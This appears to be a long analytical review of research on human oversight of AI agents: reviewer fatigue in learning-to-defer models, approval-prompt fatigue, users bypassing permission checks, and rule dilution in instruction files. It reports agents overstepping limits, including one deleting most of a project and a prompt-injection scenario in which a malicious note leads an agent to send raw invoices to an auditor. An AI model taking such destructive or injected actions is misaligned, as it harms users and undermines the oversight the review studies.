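Turan credits *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) with the idea that a system's own requests can wear down its reviewer. The paper presents FALCON, a method for learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a human expert. Earlier methods mostly assumed that the expert performs equally well all day.

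In FALCON, the expert's accuracy first rises and then falls. If $\rho$ is the number of cases the expert has handled in the session, accuracy is

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \rho_1 \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \text{if } \rho > \rho_1 \end{cases}$$

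The expert starts at $w_0$, warms up to $w_{\text{peak}}$ by case $\rho_1$, and then declines towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is half complete at case $\rho_2$, and $k$ sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example settings, applied to a session of 200 cases, gives an expert who improves from 90% to 100% over the first 10 cases, then falls to 85% by the 75th and close to 70% by the 120th. Unlike Turan's curve, this one includes a warm-up, so a reviewer who sees very few requests may never reach their best, and a few extra requests can raise the catch rate.

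Handing over a case now makes the expert less reliable later, so the system can't judge each case in isolation. Zhang and colleagues treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. It works as follows:

1. The system sees the current case and the number of cases the expert has already handled.
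2. It decides the case itself or hands it over. Handing over adds one to the expert's workload.
3. It earns a point if the final answer is correct.
4. Over the whole session, the share of cases handed over has to stay between a lower and an upper limit.

During training, a penalty on handing cases to humans grows whenever the share handed over exceeds the upper limit, and a similar penalty grows whenever it falls below the lower one. For a target of 60%, the limits are 55% and 65%. The system so learns to use a fixed amount of human attention on the cases where it helps most, which a single fixed threshold can't do.

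Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four older methods on four sets of images, using simulated experts. They scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases the AI decides alone, which is roughly the average accuracy over all ways of dividing the work. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On one set, which has everyday images in 100 categories, they also varied how quickly the expert tired.

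| Expert's accuracy during the session | FALCON | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Peaks after about 40 cases, then declines gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 72.4 | 67.4 |

In these runs, the methods had trained on the same fatigue pattern used in the test. Taking fatigue into account improved results by less than one point when the expert hardly tired and by five points when the expert tired quickly. Zhang and colleagues also report that, under normal and rapid fatigue, dividing the work between the AI and the human gave better results than leaving it all to either one. Dividing the work had no such advantage when the expert performed well throughout.

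This result gives only limited independent support for a moderate escalation rate, because part of the effect has no counterpart in approvals. In FALCON, the expert answers instead of the AI. The AI alone was right about 65% of the time on the 100-category set, so handing a case to an expert whose accuracy had fallen below 50% made a wrong answer to that case more likely. An approval prompt only adds a human veto to an action that would otherwise run, so it can do harm only through its effect on later requests, as in Turan's model.

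There is little human evidence behind FALCON. All the experts are simulated, every case tires them equally, and they recover only between sessions. As a check, Zhang and colleagues made the simulated expert follow a fatigue curve from an earlier study of people reading mammograms, in which the share of cancers correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still beat the other methods.

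That decline is far gentler than the one Turan assumes. By the general condition, if an approver's catch rate fell from 78% to 66% when an organisation moved from selective to full escalation, full escalation would still catch more dangerous actions unless the selective setting already sent over 85% of them to the reviewer. However, reading mammograms is a trained specialist's main task, and clicking through an agent's commands may well tire people faster.

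Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) do not use the fixed curve in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their system estimates a person's current reliability from the pattern of their accuracy over a session and from which of their recent answers were right. They point out that accuracy need not fall steadily, since a radiologist may tire during the morning and recover after lunch. In one test, they replayed the actual answers of three people who had labelled images. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be chance.

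This approach needs feedback, but approvals provide little of it. A wrongly approved command may look like any other until it does damage, and many never do any. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely hands over cases can't detect when the expert has recovered. A drawback of very light escalation is therefore that the organisation learns little about how good its reviewers are.

### An index that rewards AI freedom

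A much broader simulation also seems to favour moderate governance. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models society with a few equations for human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict. Its "coexistence index" is 0.991 under moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much.

This is poor evidence about incidents. The index is high only if AI development is also high, so heavy governance scores lower simply for restricting AI. Conflict is closer to harm, and it also has a U shape, with values of 0.374 under no governance, 0.060 under moderate governance and 0.207 under too much. But these are abstract quantities in three chosen settings, and Chakraborty presents the runs as tests of the model's internal consistency rather than measurements of real societies.

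### Busy reviewers

The catch rate can fall even when reviewers aren't tired. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a queue in which time spent checking one AI output delays all the others. As the queue grows, a sensible reviewer checks only the outputs that look riskiest and lets the rest pass. The general condition applies here as it does to fatigue, because a higher escalation rate lowers the share of dangerous requests that get a proper review.

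Congestion has milder consequences than fatigue, though, because a busy reviewer chooses what to skip, while Turan's tired reviewer misses severe and trivial dangers alike. In the *Queue & AI* model, the reviewer checks more when an undetected error would do more harm. Congestion would therefore mostly let smaller mistakes through if people can recognise a potentially disastrous command at a glance, but not if the command looks routine.

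Waiting times can also grow abruptly. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies standard queueing theory to requests for approval. For one reviewer who can handle $\mu$ requests an hour and receives $\lambda$, with both arrivals and review times varying at random, the average wait in hours is

$$W = \frac{\lambda/\mu}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour and 10 arrive each hour, the average wait is 3 minutes. At 18 an hour the wait is 27 minutes, and at 19 it is 57 minutes. A slightly stricter escalation rule can therefore overwhelm a team that was coping well, which is why *SARC* holds that an organisation can't set its escalation rules separately from its staffing.

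Delay alone does not let a dangerous action through if the action has to wait for a reviewer's decision. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models that case with a reviewer who is always right, and finds that more escalation causes congestion and lost time. Delay becomes dangerous when the action runs before the review, because the reviewer may reach it too late to undo it. Delay can also let dangerous actions through if people who are tired of waiting bypass the control.

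How much reviewers still catch at a given load matters more in practice than whether they are tired or merely busy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. It also recommends slipping known errors in among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them under normal working conditions. An organisation that ran this test at several loads could replace Turan's assumed curve with one measured on its own staff.

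## What happens to real reviewers as approval requests pile up?

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closest to measuring the fatigue curve instead of assuming it. Participants missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and missed nearly all of them after 50 prompts.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so a wrong approval did no damage.

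The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, and this overlap in failures makes a second layer less useful.

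Results also got worse as sessions went on. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. For comparison, ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so the testers may have been doing little better than chance by the end. (The two figures come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough guide.)

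### How much of the failure is fatigue?

Fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. If every tester had caught commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. They would still have missed about 874, which is 96% of the 910 they actually missed. Even the early rate is lower than that of Turan's simulated reviewer, which starts out perfect and never falls below 20%.

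The drop from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and different people who saw it late. Testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would put more careless people in the late group. Anthropic does not report how it chose when each tester saw the command or how many testers were in each group.

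Another possibility is that the testers were already in the habit of paying little attention to approval requests. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of 107 software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Inattention that had built up over months would lower the catch rate from the first prompt of an experiment, and a short break would not fix it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest that people who delegate their work may also lose the skills they need to judge it, an even slower decline. They draw on an older idea from automation research that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation, so it gives reason for concern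 about approvals but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

The overall figure of 13.6% is statistically precise but probably too pessimistic for people with something to lose. The testers had no code of their own at risk and no reason to care what happened to the test machine, so they may have mainly wanted to finish the task. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, but they had no way to know that the prompts mattered. The result also depends on which dangerous commands the study used, and Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace human approval with its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would make little sense if 13.6% were the best that human review could achieve.

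A much smaller experiment shows how much the rate can vary. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

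The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

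Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers caught over three times as large a share of dangerous actions as Anthropic's testers did. They had no other task, saw few prompts, and on average half of those prompts involved a dangerous action. All three conditions probably helped, but the people and the actions differed too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. Giving the volunteers more information raised the catch rate further, though the gain from the third format to the fourth could be chance. The extra information also made reviews slower and led people to refuse more harmless actions.

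Reducing the number of prompts brought no visible gain in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, a model let eight legitimate actions run automatically, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

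Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but results from the third group in Yan's experiment suggest that something besides the number of prompts matters. These participants first wrote standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the study did not test this, and some of them joined after random assignment had ended. Overreach is also milder than danger, and most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many users would welcome.

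### When asking about fewer actions catches more

The measured decline in Anthropic's experiment is steep enough to make selective review worthwhile, but only with a reasonably good method of selection. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% of those after that. An agent proposes 100 actions that are all equally likely to be dangerous. If the reviewer sees all of them, they catch

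$$0.5 \times 17\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 11\%$$

Suppose a check selects 50 actions for review and lets the others run. If the selected half contains a share *d* of the danger, the reviewer catches 17% × *d*, which is more than 11% only if *d* is above about 65%. If all the actions are equally risky, any half contains 50% of the danger, and the reviewer catches 8.5%. Selection helps only if the actions differ in risk and the check picks out the riskier half.

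The required accuracy depends on the length of the session. In each row below, the check selects 50 actions.

| Actions in the session | Danger caught if the reviewer sees everything | Share of the danger the selected 50 must contain | Share they would contain at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.0% | 88% | 83% |
| 100 | 11.0% | 65% | 50% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 47% | 25% |
| 500 | 6.2% | 36% | 10% |

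In a session of 60 actions, the check only needs to be slightly better than random, but there is also little to gain. In a session of 500, the tenth of actions it selects has to contain more than a third of the danger, which is hard for a weak check but easy for a good one.

On these figures, even perfect selection can't raise the catch rate above 17%, because it only keeps the reviewer performing as well as they did early on. Two fresh reviewers reviewing 50 actions each would also catch 17%, with no check needed to identify the dangerous half. If a check could identify nearly all the dangerous actions, letting it block them directly would stop far more of them than passing them to a reviewer who approves 83%.

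Making approval prompts more informative could help more than reducing their number. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer would take about 27 minutes to review 100 short prompts and about 28 minutes to review 50 of the most informative kind. The reviewer would catch 45% of all dangerous actions with the short prompts, or 75.8% of those in the selected half with the informative ones. Reviewing only that half would therefore catch more if it contained more than about 59% of the dangerous actions. This estimate ignores fatigue and assumes that the rates would be the same in ordinary work, where dangerous actions are much rarer. But it shows how an organisation that asks for approval less often could use the time saved to have reviewers read more informative prompts.

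### Plans and finished work

Users seem much more willing to challenge an agent's plan than a single command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing systems that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step, and notes that a plan gives them far more information than the usual prompt, which shows a raw command on a single line.

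The two percentages suggest that people are engaging with plans, but they don't show that people who review plans stop more danger, because they measure only how often people refuse. Users may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, misses a requirement or needs another draft. If 5 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a 3% refusal rate would mean 30 refusals, which could include all five dangerous commands or none. Both percentages also come from ordinary use, where nobody knows how many of the plans or commands deserved refusal.

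A more basic limitation of plans is that a person approves them before the agent encounters whatever might lead it astray. In the invoice example, a sensible plan to total the invoices and email the auditor would have contained no hint of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. If reviewers approved only plans, they would lose the later chance to notice the agent departing from them.

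People can instead review the work after it is finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent for as long as they liked.

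Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the study required, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check itself. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it showed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

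This study did not test approval prompts, and six tasks are too few to say much about fatigue. If anything, participants became more attentive with repetition. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. Practice may explain part of the rise, but several participants said that learning of a failure had made them check more carefully. People who approve commands rarely get such feedback, and it could plausibly make them more attentive.

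The benefit may be brief, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. If the result held up, the effect of any warning would fade over a long series of harmless requests, even for a reviewer who was not tired.

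Reviewing finished work also requires a way to undo it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user reviews the actual changes to files instead of guessing what a command will do. This can replace many approvals for edits and deletions. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. It doesn't control actions outside the file system, such as sending an email.

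### People who stop seeing the prompts

A reviewer who pays little attention still sees each prompt and occasionally refuses one. A user who bypasses the prompts catches nothing at that stage, and the setting may stay in place for months. Bypass is common in the usage data that Anthropic published for Claude Code:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. This share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
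- 62% had at some point either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the checks.

Many of the rules remove far more control than they appear to. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with `python` lets a Python program delete files, send data or start other programs. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and that another 43% have rules of this kind, which it considers almost equivalent to allowing any command. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly half would have effectively removed approval for shell commands. If they are shares of only those with rules, about a quarter of all users would have done so.

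The 62% probably overstates the problem because it includes anyone who ever clicked "don't ask again", perhaps for a harmless command. The 25% is a better guide to exposure because it counts sessions. But some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines, where skipping the prompts was sensible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

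In 2008, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham proposed that employees have a "compliance budget", a limit on the effort and inconvenience they will put up with for the sake of security. On this view, every security measure uses up some of the budget, and once it runs out, people look for ways around the rules. This could explain why people bypass controls that they might accept individually.

If this idea applies to approvals, a pointless prompt does harm even when the user answers it correctly. It uses as much of the budget as a useful prompt that needs the same effort, and it brings the user closer to switching off both. The budget also covers everything else the employer asks for, so a team with strict password rules and slow code reviews might abandon approvals sooner than a team that uses the same agent but has fewer other demands. Fatigue would lower the catch rate gradually with each request,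 whereas an exhausted budget would drop it to zero once the user changes a setting.

Practitioners describe something similar. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them before running the survey, and one said that approvals defeat the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. These shares may not apply to practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited through their contacts and online communities. People also tend to overstate how careful they are.

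The same survey provides some evidence that reviewers pay most attention to the requests that matter most. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If so, much of the skimming would be harmless. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is hard to reconcile with these answers unless the lack of real stakes made the testers much less careful.

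Selective attention also works only if dangerous requests are easy to spot. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate ways an agent might depart from their wishes. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about described scenarios, not measurements of what people detect, but they suggest that a busy reviewer may not recognise the worst requests at a glance.

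Some users who stop approving each command still supervise the agent by watching it and stopping it when it goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the agent may catch problems that no single approval prompt would reveal, but a destructive command can finish before anyone intervenes.

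### From bypass to incidents

Low attention and widespread bypass have been measured, though imperfectly, but it is an inference that they lead to more incidents. The most direct evidence for this inference is a set of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which Zhong and colleagues collected from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated impact.

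The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the action ran under automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. Some reports belong to both groups. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A more attentive reviewer might still have approved it.

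One report comes close to showing how a strict control can lead to an incident. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user might have left the protection on if it had allowed the agent to delete those duplicates and nothing else.

The reports can't show how often this happens, because people publish unusual and dramatic failures, and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. These figures are too weak to show whether bypassing checks raises the risk or hardly affects it, because the reports cover 13 tools over two years, and many users with automatic approval may have chosen it for low-risk work.

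Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to approve everything. This is plausible, and Gusto, an Anthropic customer, similarly says it adopted the classifier because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the prompts. Neither source measures how bypassing changes with the number of prompts. Users might also be relaxing their controls because agents have become more reliable, in which case the growth in allow-rules would have little to do with heavy governance.

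In the earlier example of 100 actions, suppose some users switch off the prompts when the software asks about every action, but nobody does when it asks about a selected 50. The last column gives the share of users who would have to switch off the prompts before asking about all 100 caught less danger overall than asking about the 50.

| Share of the danger in the selected half | Danger caught by reviewing that half | Bypass needed to make full review worse |
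|---|---|---|
| 50% (random selection) | 8.5% | 23% |
| 60% | 10.2% | 7% |
| 70% | 11.9% | None, full review is already worse |

So a fairly modest amount of bypass would be enough to produce a U shape, even with a check only slightly better than random. The additional prompts would have to cause this extra bypass, and the example assumes that people who switch off the prompts do work as risky as everyone else's and don't supervise it in other ways. The 25% of sessions that start without checks can't be used in the table as it stands, because some of those users would skip the prompts however few there were.

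A software company could settle this by randomly giving some users more approval prompts than others and counting the harmful actions that ran, including in sessions where users had switched the prompts off. Anthropic compared harm in production sessions under manual approval and under its classifier, but it varied who reviewed the actions rather than how many approvals people faced.

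## Do more written rules make an AI system follow them less?

The argument that more governance steadily reduces incidents is weaker for written rules, because each added rule could make a model less likely to follow the others. This effect, called rule dilution, resembles the fatigue of a reviewer who faces too many requests. Experiments find it fairly consistently when a model has to apply dozens or hundreds of rules at once, but the few studies of ordinary instruction files have not found it.

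### Two ways to score a list

Researchers usually measure rule dilution by asking a model to write a text that follows a set of rules a program can check, such as "write five paragraphs" or "use the word *harbour*". They report the share of rules the model followed, or the share of answers that satisfied every rule.

The second score falls as the list grows even if there is no dilution. If a model follows each rule with probability $q$, independently of the others, then

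$$\text{share of answers that satisfy all } N \text{ rules} = q^N$$

A model that follows each rule 99% of the time follows every rule in 90% of its answers when there are 10 rules, but in only 20% when there are 160.

In a 2025 experiment by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed a rule 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% of the time when there were ten. The share of answers that satisfied every rule fell from 94% to 21%. If the model had still followed each of the ten rules 94% of the time, that share would have fallen to about 54% (0.94 to the power of 10). So more than half of the drop came from having more chances to fail, and the rest from dilution, meaning that the model followed each rule less often when there were more of them.

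### From 10 rules to 160

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under lists of 10 to 160 rules. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, a paragraph count, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each of six list lengths, for a total of 4,800.

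The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule. The last column shows the calculated share for 40 rules if compliance with each rule had stayed the same as with ten rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 40 rules without dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 71% |
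| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 12% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no model wrote an essay that satisfied them all. Four of the five models did far worse at 40 rules than the calculation predicts, which points to dilution. For Qwen 27B, the extra chances to fail explain nearly all of the decline. The calculation probably understates dilution, though, because the average rule got easier as the lists grew. The five fixed rules are harder than the rules about words, and they make up half of a ten-rule list but only an eighth of a 40-rule list. Eliav avoids comparing average compliance between list lengths for the same reason.

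Changing how the list was presented did not prevent the collapse. Eliav tried four formats and placed the rules either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or in the user's message. At 160 rules, moving the list to the user's message raised average compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. An organisation could gain a little by choosing the better placement, but it would have to test its own model to find out which that is.

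Eliav recommends a redesign once about 40 rules apply simultaneously, for example by splitting the rules across several steps. The experiment did not test whether splitting them restores compliance, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

A score of zero also sounds worse than it is, because an essay that satisfied 79 of 80 rules counts as a failure even if it only missed a required word, which harms nobody. The all-rules score is a good guide to incidents only if breaking any single rule would cause an incident.

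### Rules that get in each other's way

All the rules in Eliav's experiment apply to the same essay, so they can make one another harder to follow. Fitting dozens of required words into an essay of limited length is difficult even for someone who forgets nothing. Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that most tests of this kind confuse the number of rules with the difficulty of the task. In one test that the paper cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time with five other style rules. Six rules are not many to remember, so competition between them may explain much of this drop, although such data can't show how much.

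Kutomanov therefore designed rules that can't conflict. Each rule requires the model to replace one word with another while copying a meaningless list of words. Each place in the list has only one correct answer, and no replacement restricts any other. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and covered 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests.

Compliance still declined as the list of rules grew. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, and about 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Competition between rules can explain part of the decline in other tests, but dilution also occurs without it.

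Kutomanov also separated the effect of the list's length from the effects of the text's length, the position of the word in the answer, the position of the rule in the list and the share of words that needed replacing. If $p$ is the probability of a correct replacement, the log-odds

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

fell by about 0.43 each time the number of rules doubled, with the other factors held constant. For a model that gets 95% of replacements right, one doubling would lower this to about 92.5%. That is a gentle decline, with no sudden threshold between 1 rule and 128.

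The share of words that needed replacing mattered more than the number of rules. Going from very rare replacements to replacing every word worsened performance by about 9.4 on the same scale, while lengthening the list from 1 rule to 128 worsened it by about 3. If governance rules behaved similarly, a rule that rarely applies would be a smaller burden than one that applies at every step. But these results come from one small model on an artificial copying task, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to an agent following a company policy.

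The model also lost its place in the text altogether in 995 requests, about a third. Among texts with the same length and share of replacements, the number of rules did not affect how often this happened. A long task can therefore go wrong in ways that a shorter list of rules would not fix.

### Choosing which rules to load

Cutting rules also has a drawback, because a rule left out of the instruction file has no effect. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, model the choice between keeping and cutting rules in coding agents' instruction files, such as AGENTS.md. People tend to add to these files and seldom delete from them. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 1,867 software projects in which such files more than doubled in size over their lifetime.

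In the model, the net value of a file $S$ is

$$R(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, q_i(S) - \kappa\, C(S)$$

Here $w_i$ is the value per session of always following rule $i$ when it is relevant, which is negative for a harmful rule. $q_i(S)$ is the probability that the agent follows rule $i$ when it is relevant, which depends on what else is in the file. $C(S)$ is the file's length in tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for, and $\kappa$ is the cost per token.

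The model makes two main assumptions about compliance:

- Adding a rule never raises compliance with the rules already in the file.
- The agent has a fixed attention capacity $\bar{Q}$. Even if every rule in the file were relevant, it would follow at most $\bar{Q}$ of them on average, however many there were.

A limit on the file's size follows quickly. If the most valuable rule is worth $\bar{w}$ per session, the whole file can be worth at most $\bar{w}\bar{Q}$. If each rule is at least $c_{\min}$ tokens long, then $n$ rules cost at least $n \kappa c_{\min}$. A file is worth loading only if its value covers its cost, so

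$$n \le \frac{\bar{w}\,\bar{Q}}{\kappa\, c_{\min}}$$

In the paper's example, the best rule provides just enough benefit to offset loading 10,000 tokens, and the agent follows at most three rules per session on average. So no file longer than 30,000 tokens is worth loading, however many good rules are available. If every rule took at least 40 tokens, this limit would still allow up to 750 rules, though the best file might be much smaller.

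Testing each new rule alone and adding it whenever it proves useful is therefore a poor policy under these assumptions. The loss keeps growing as more rules pass the test, because the file's drawbacks can increase without limit while its benefits are capped.

Without dilution, the conclusion reverses. The file's value is then the sum of each rule's individual value, and the best policy is to add every rule whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, provided the file fits the token budget. An argument for short files based on this model therefore requires evidence that dilution occurs.

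The limit also depends on the token cost $\kappa$ and grows without bound as $\kappa$ approaches zero. The result is mainly about the rules' benefits and combined cost, and it doesn't show that a file above the limit produces more incidents than one below it. Whether such a file does depends on which rules are followed less and what those rules prevent.

Liu and colleagues show that pruning a long file by deleting the rules that the agent ignores can remove the most useful ones. Compliance records show how often the agent follows a rule, but they don't measure how useful it is to follow. An agent might often overlook a rule against deleting customer records and reliably follow one about comment style, in which case this policy would delete the rule about customer records and keep the one about style.

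### More rules followed, fewer important ones

Liu and colleagues re-scored 5,993 answers from a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues to see how compliance changes over a wide range of instruction counts. In the benchmark, models wrote business reports that had to include every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. The answers came from 24 configurations, each a model from mid-2025 or earlier with a particular reasoning setting.

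The share of rules followed fell in every configuration, from between 92% and 100% with 10 rules to between 7% and 69% with 500. The number of rules followed still rose in every configuration, from about 10 to between 34 and 345.

Yet harm could increase if the first ten rules were the important ones. Suppose they prevent serious incidents, and someone adds 490 that matter less. The table is based on the assumptions that a model follows all ten when it has no other rules, and that adding rules reduces compliance with every rule equally. The last column shows how valuable each added rule would have to be, relative to one of the first ten, for the longer list to prevent as much harm as the short one.

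| Configuration | Compliance at 500 rules | Rules followed | Important rules followed, out of 10 | Value each added rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 34 | 0.7 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 77 | 1.5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.6% | 223 | 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high reasoning | 68.9% | 345 | 6.9 | 0.9% |

For the strongest configuration, the longer list would be better overall if each added rule prevented just 1% as much harm as an important one. For the weakest, each added rule would have to prevent more than a quarter as much. If the added rules were formatting preferences that prevented no harm, the longer list would be worse in all four cases. With rule dilution, incidents could therefore follow a U shape as one organisation adds rules but fall steadily as another does, even if both use the same model.

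The equal-dilution assumption may be too pessimistic. Models often follow early rules more reliably than later ones. GPT-4o mini followed the first eight rules in Kutomanov's lists about equally well, but it followed those after the 64th clearly less well. A model might also give priority to a rule with serious consequences. The benchmark can't test this, because no required word matters more than any other.

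The number of rules followed can also fall. Liu and colleagues took 3,200 items from real instruction files and had a model rewrite 2,560 of them as checkable instructions about words. Most of these apply only to one type of text, such as an email. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then did 60 writing tasks with files of different sizes. These are the average numbers of relevant rules they followed, after subtracting matches expected by chance:

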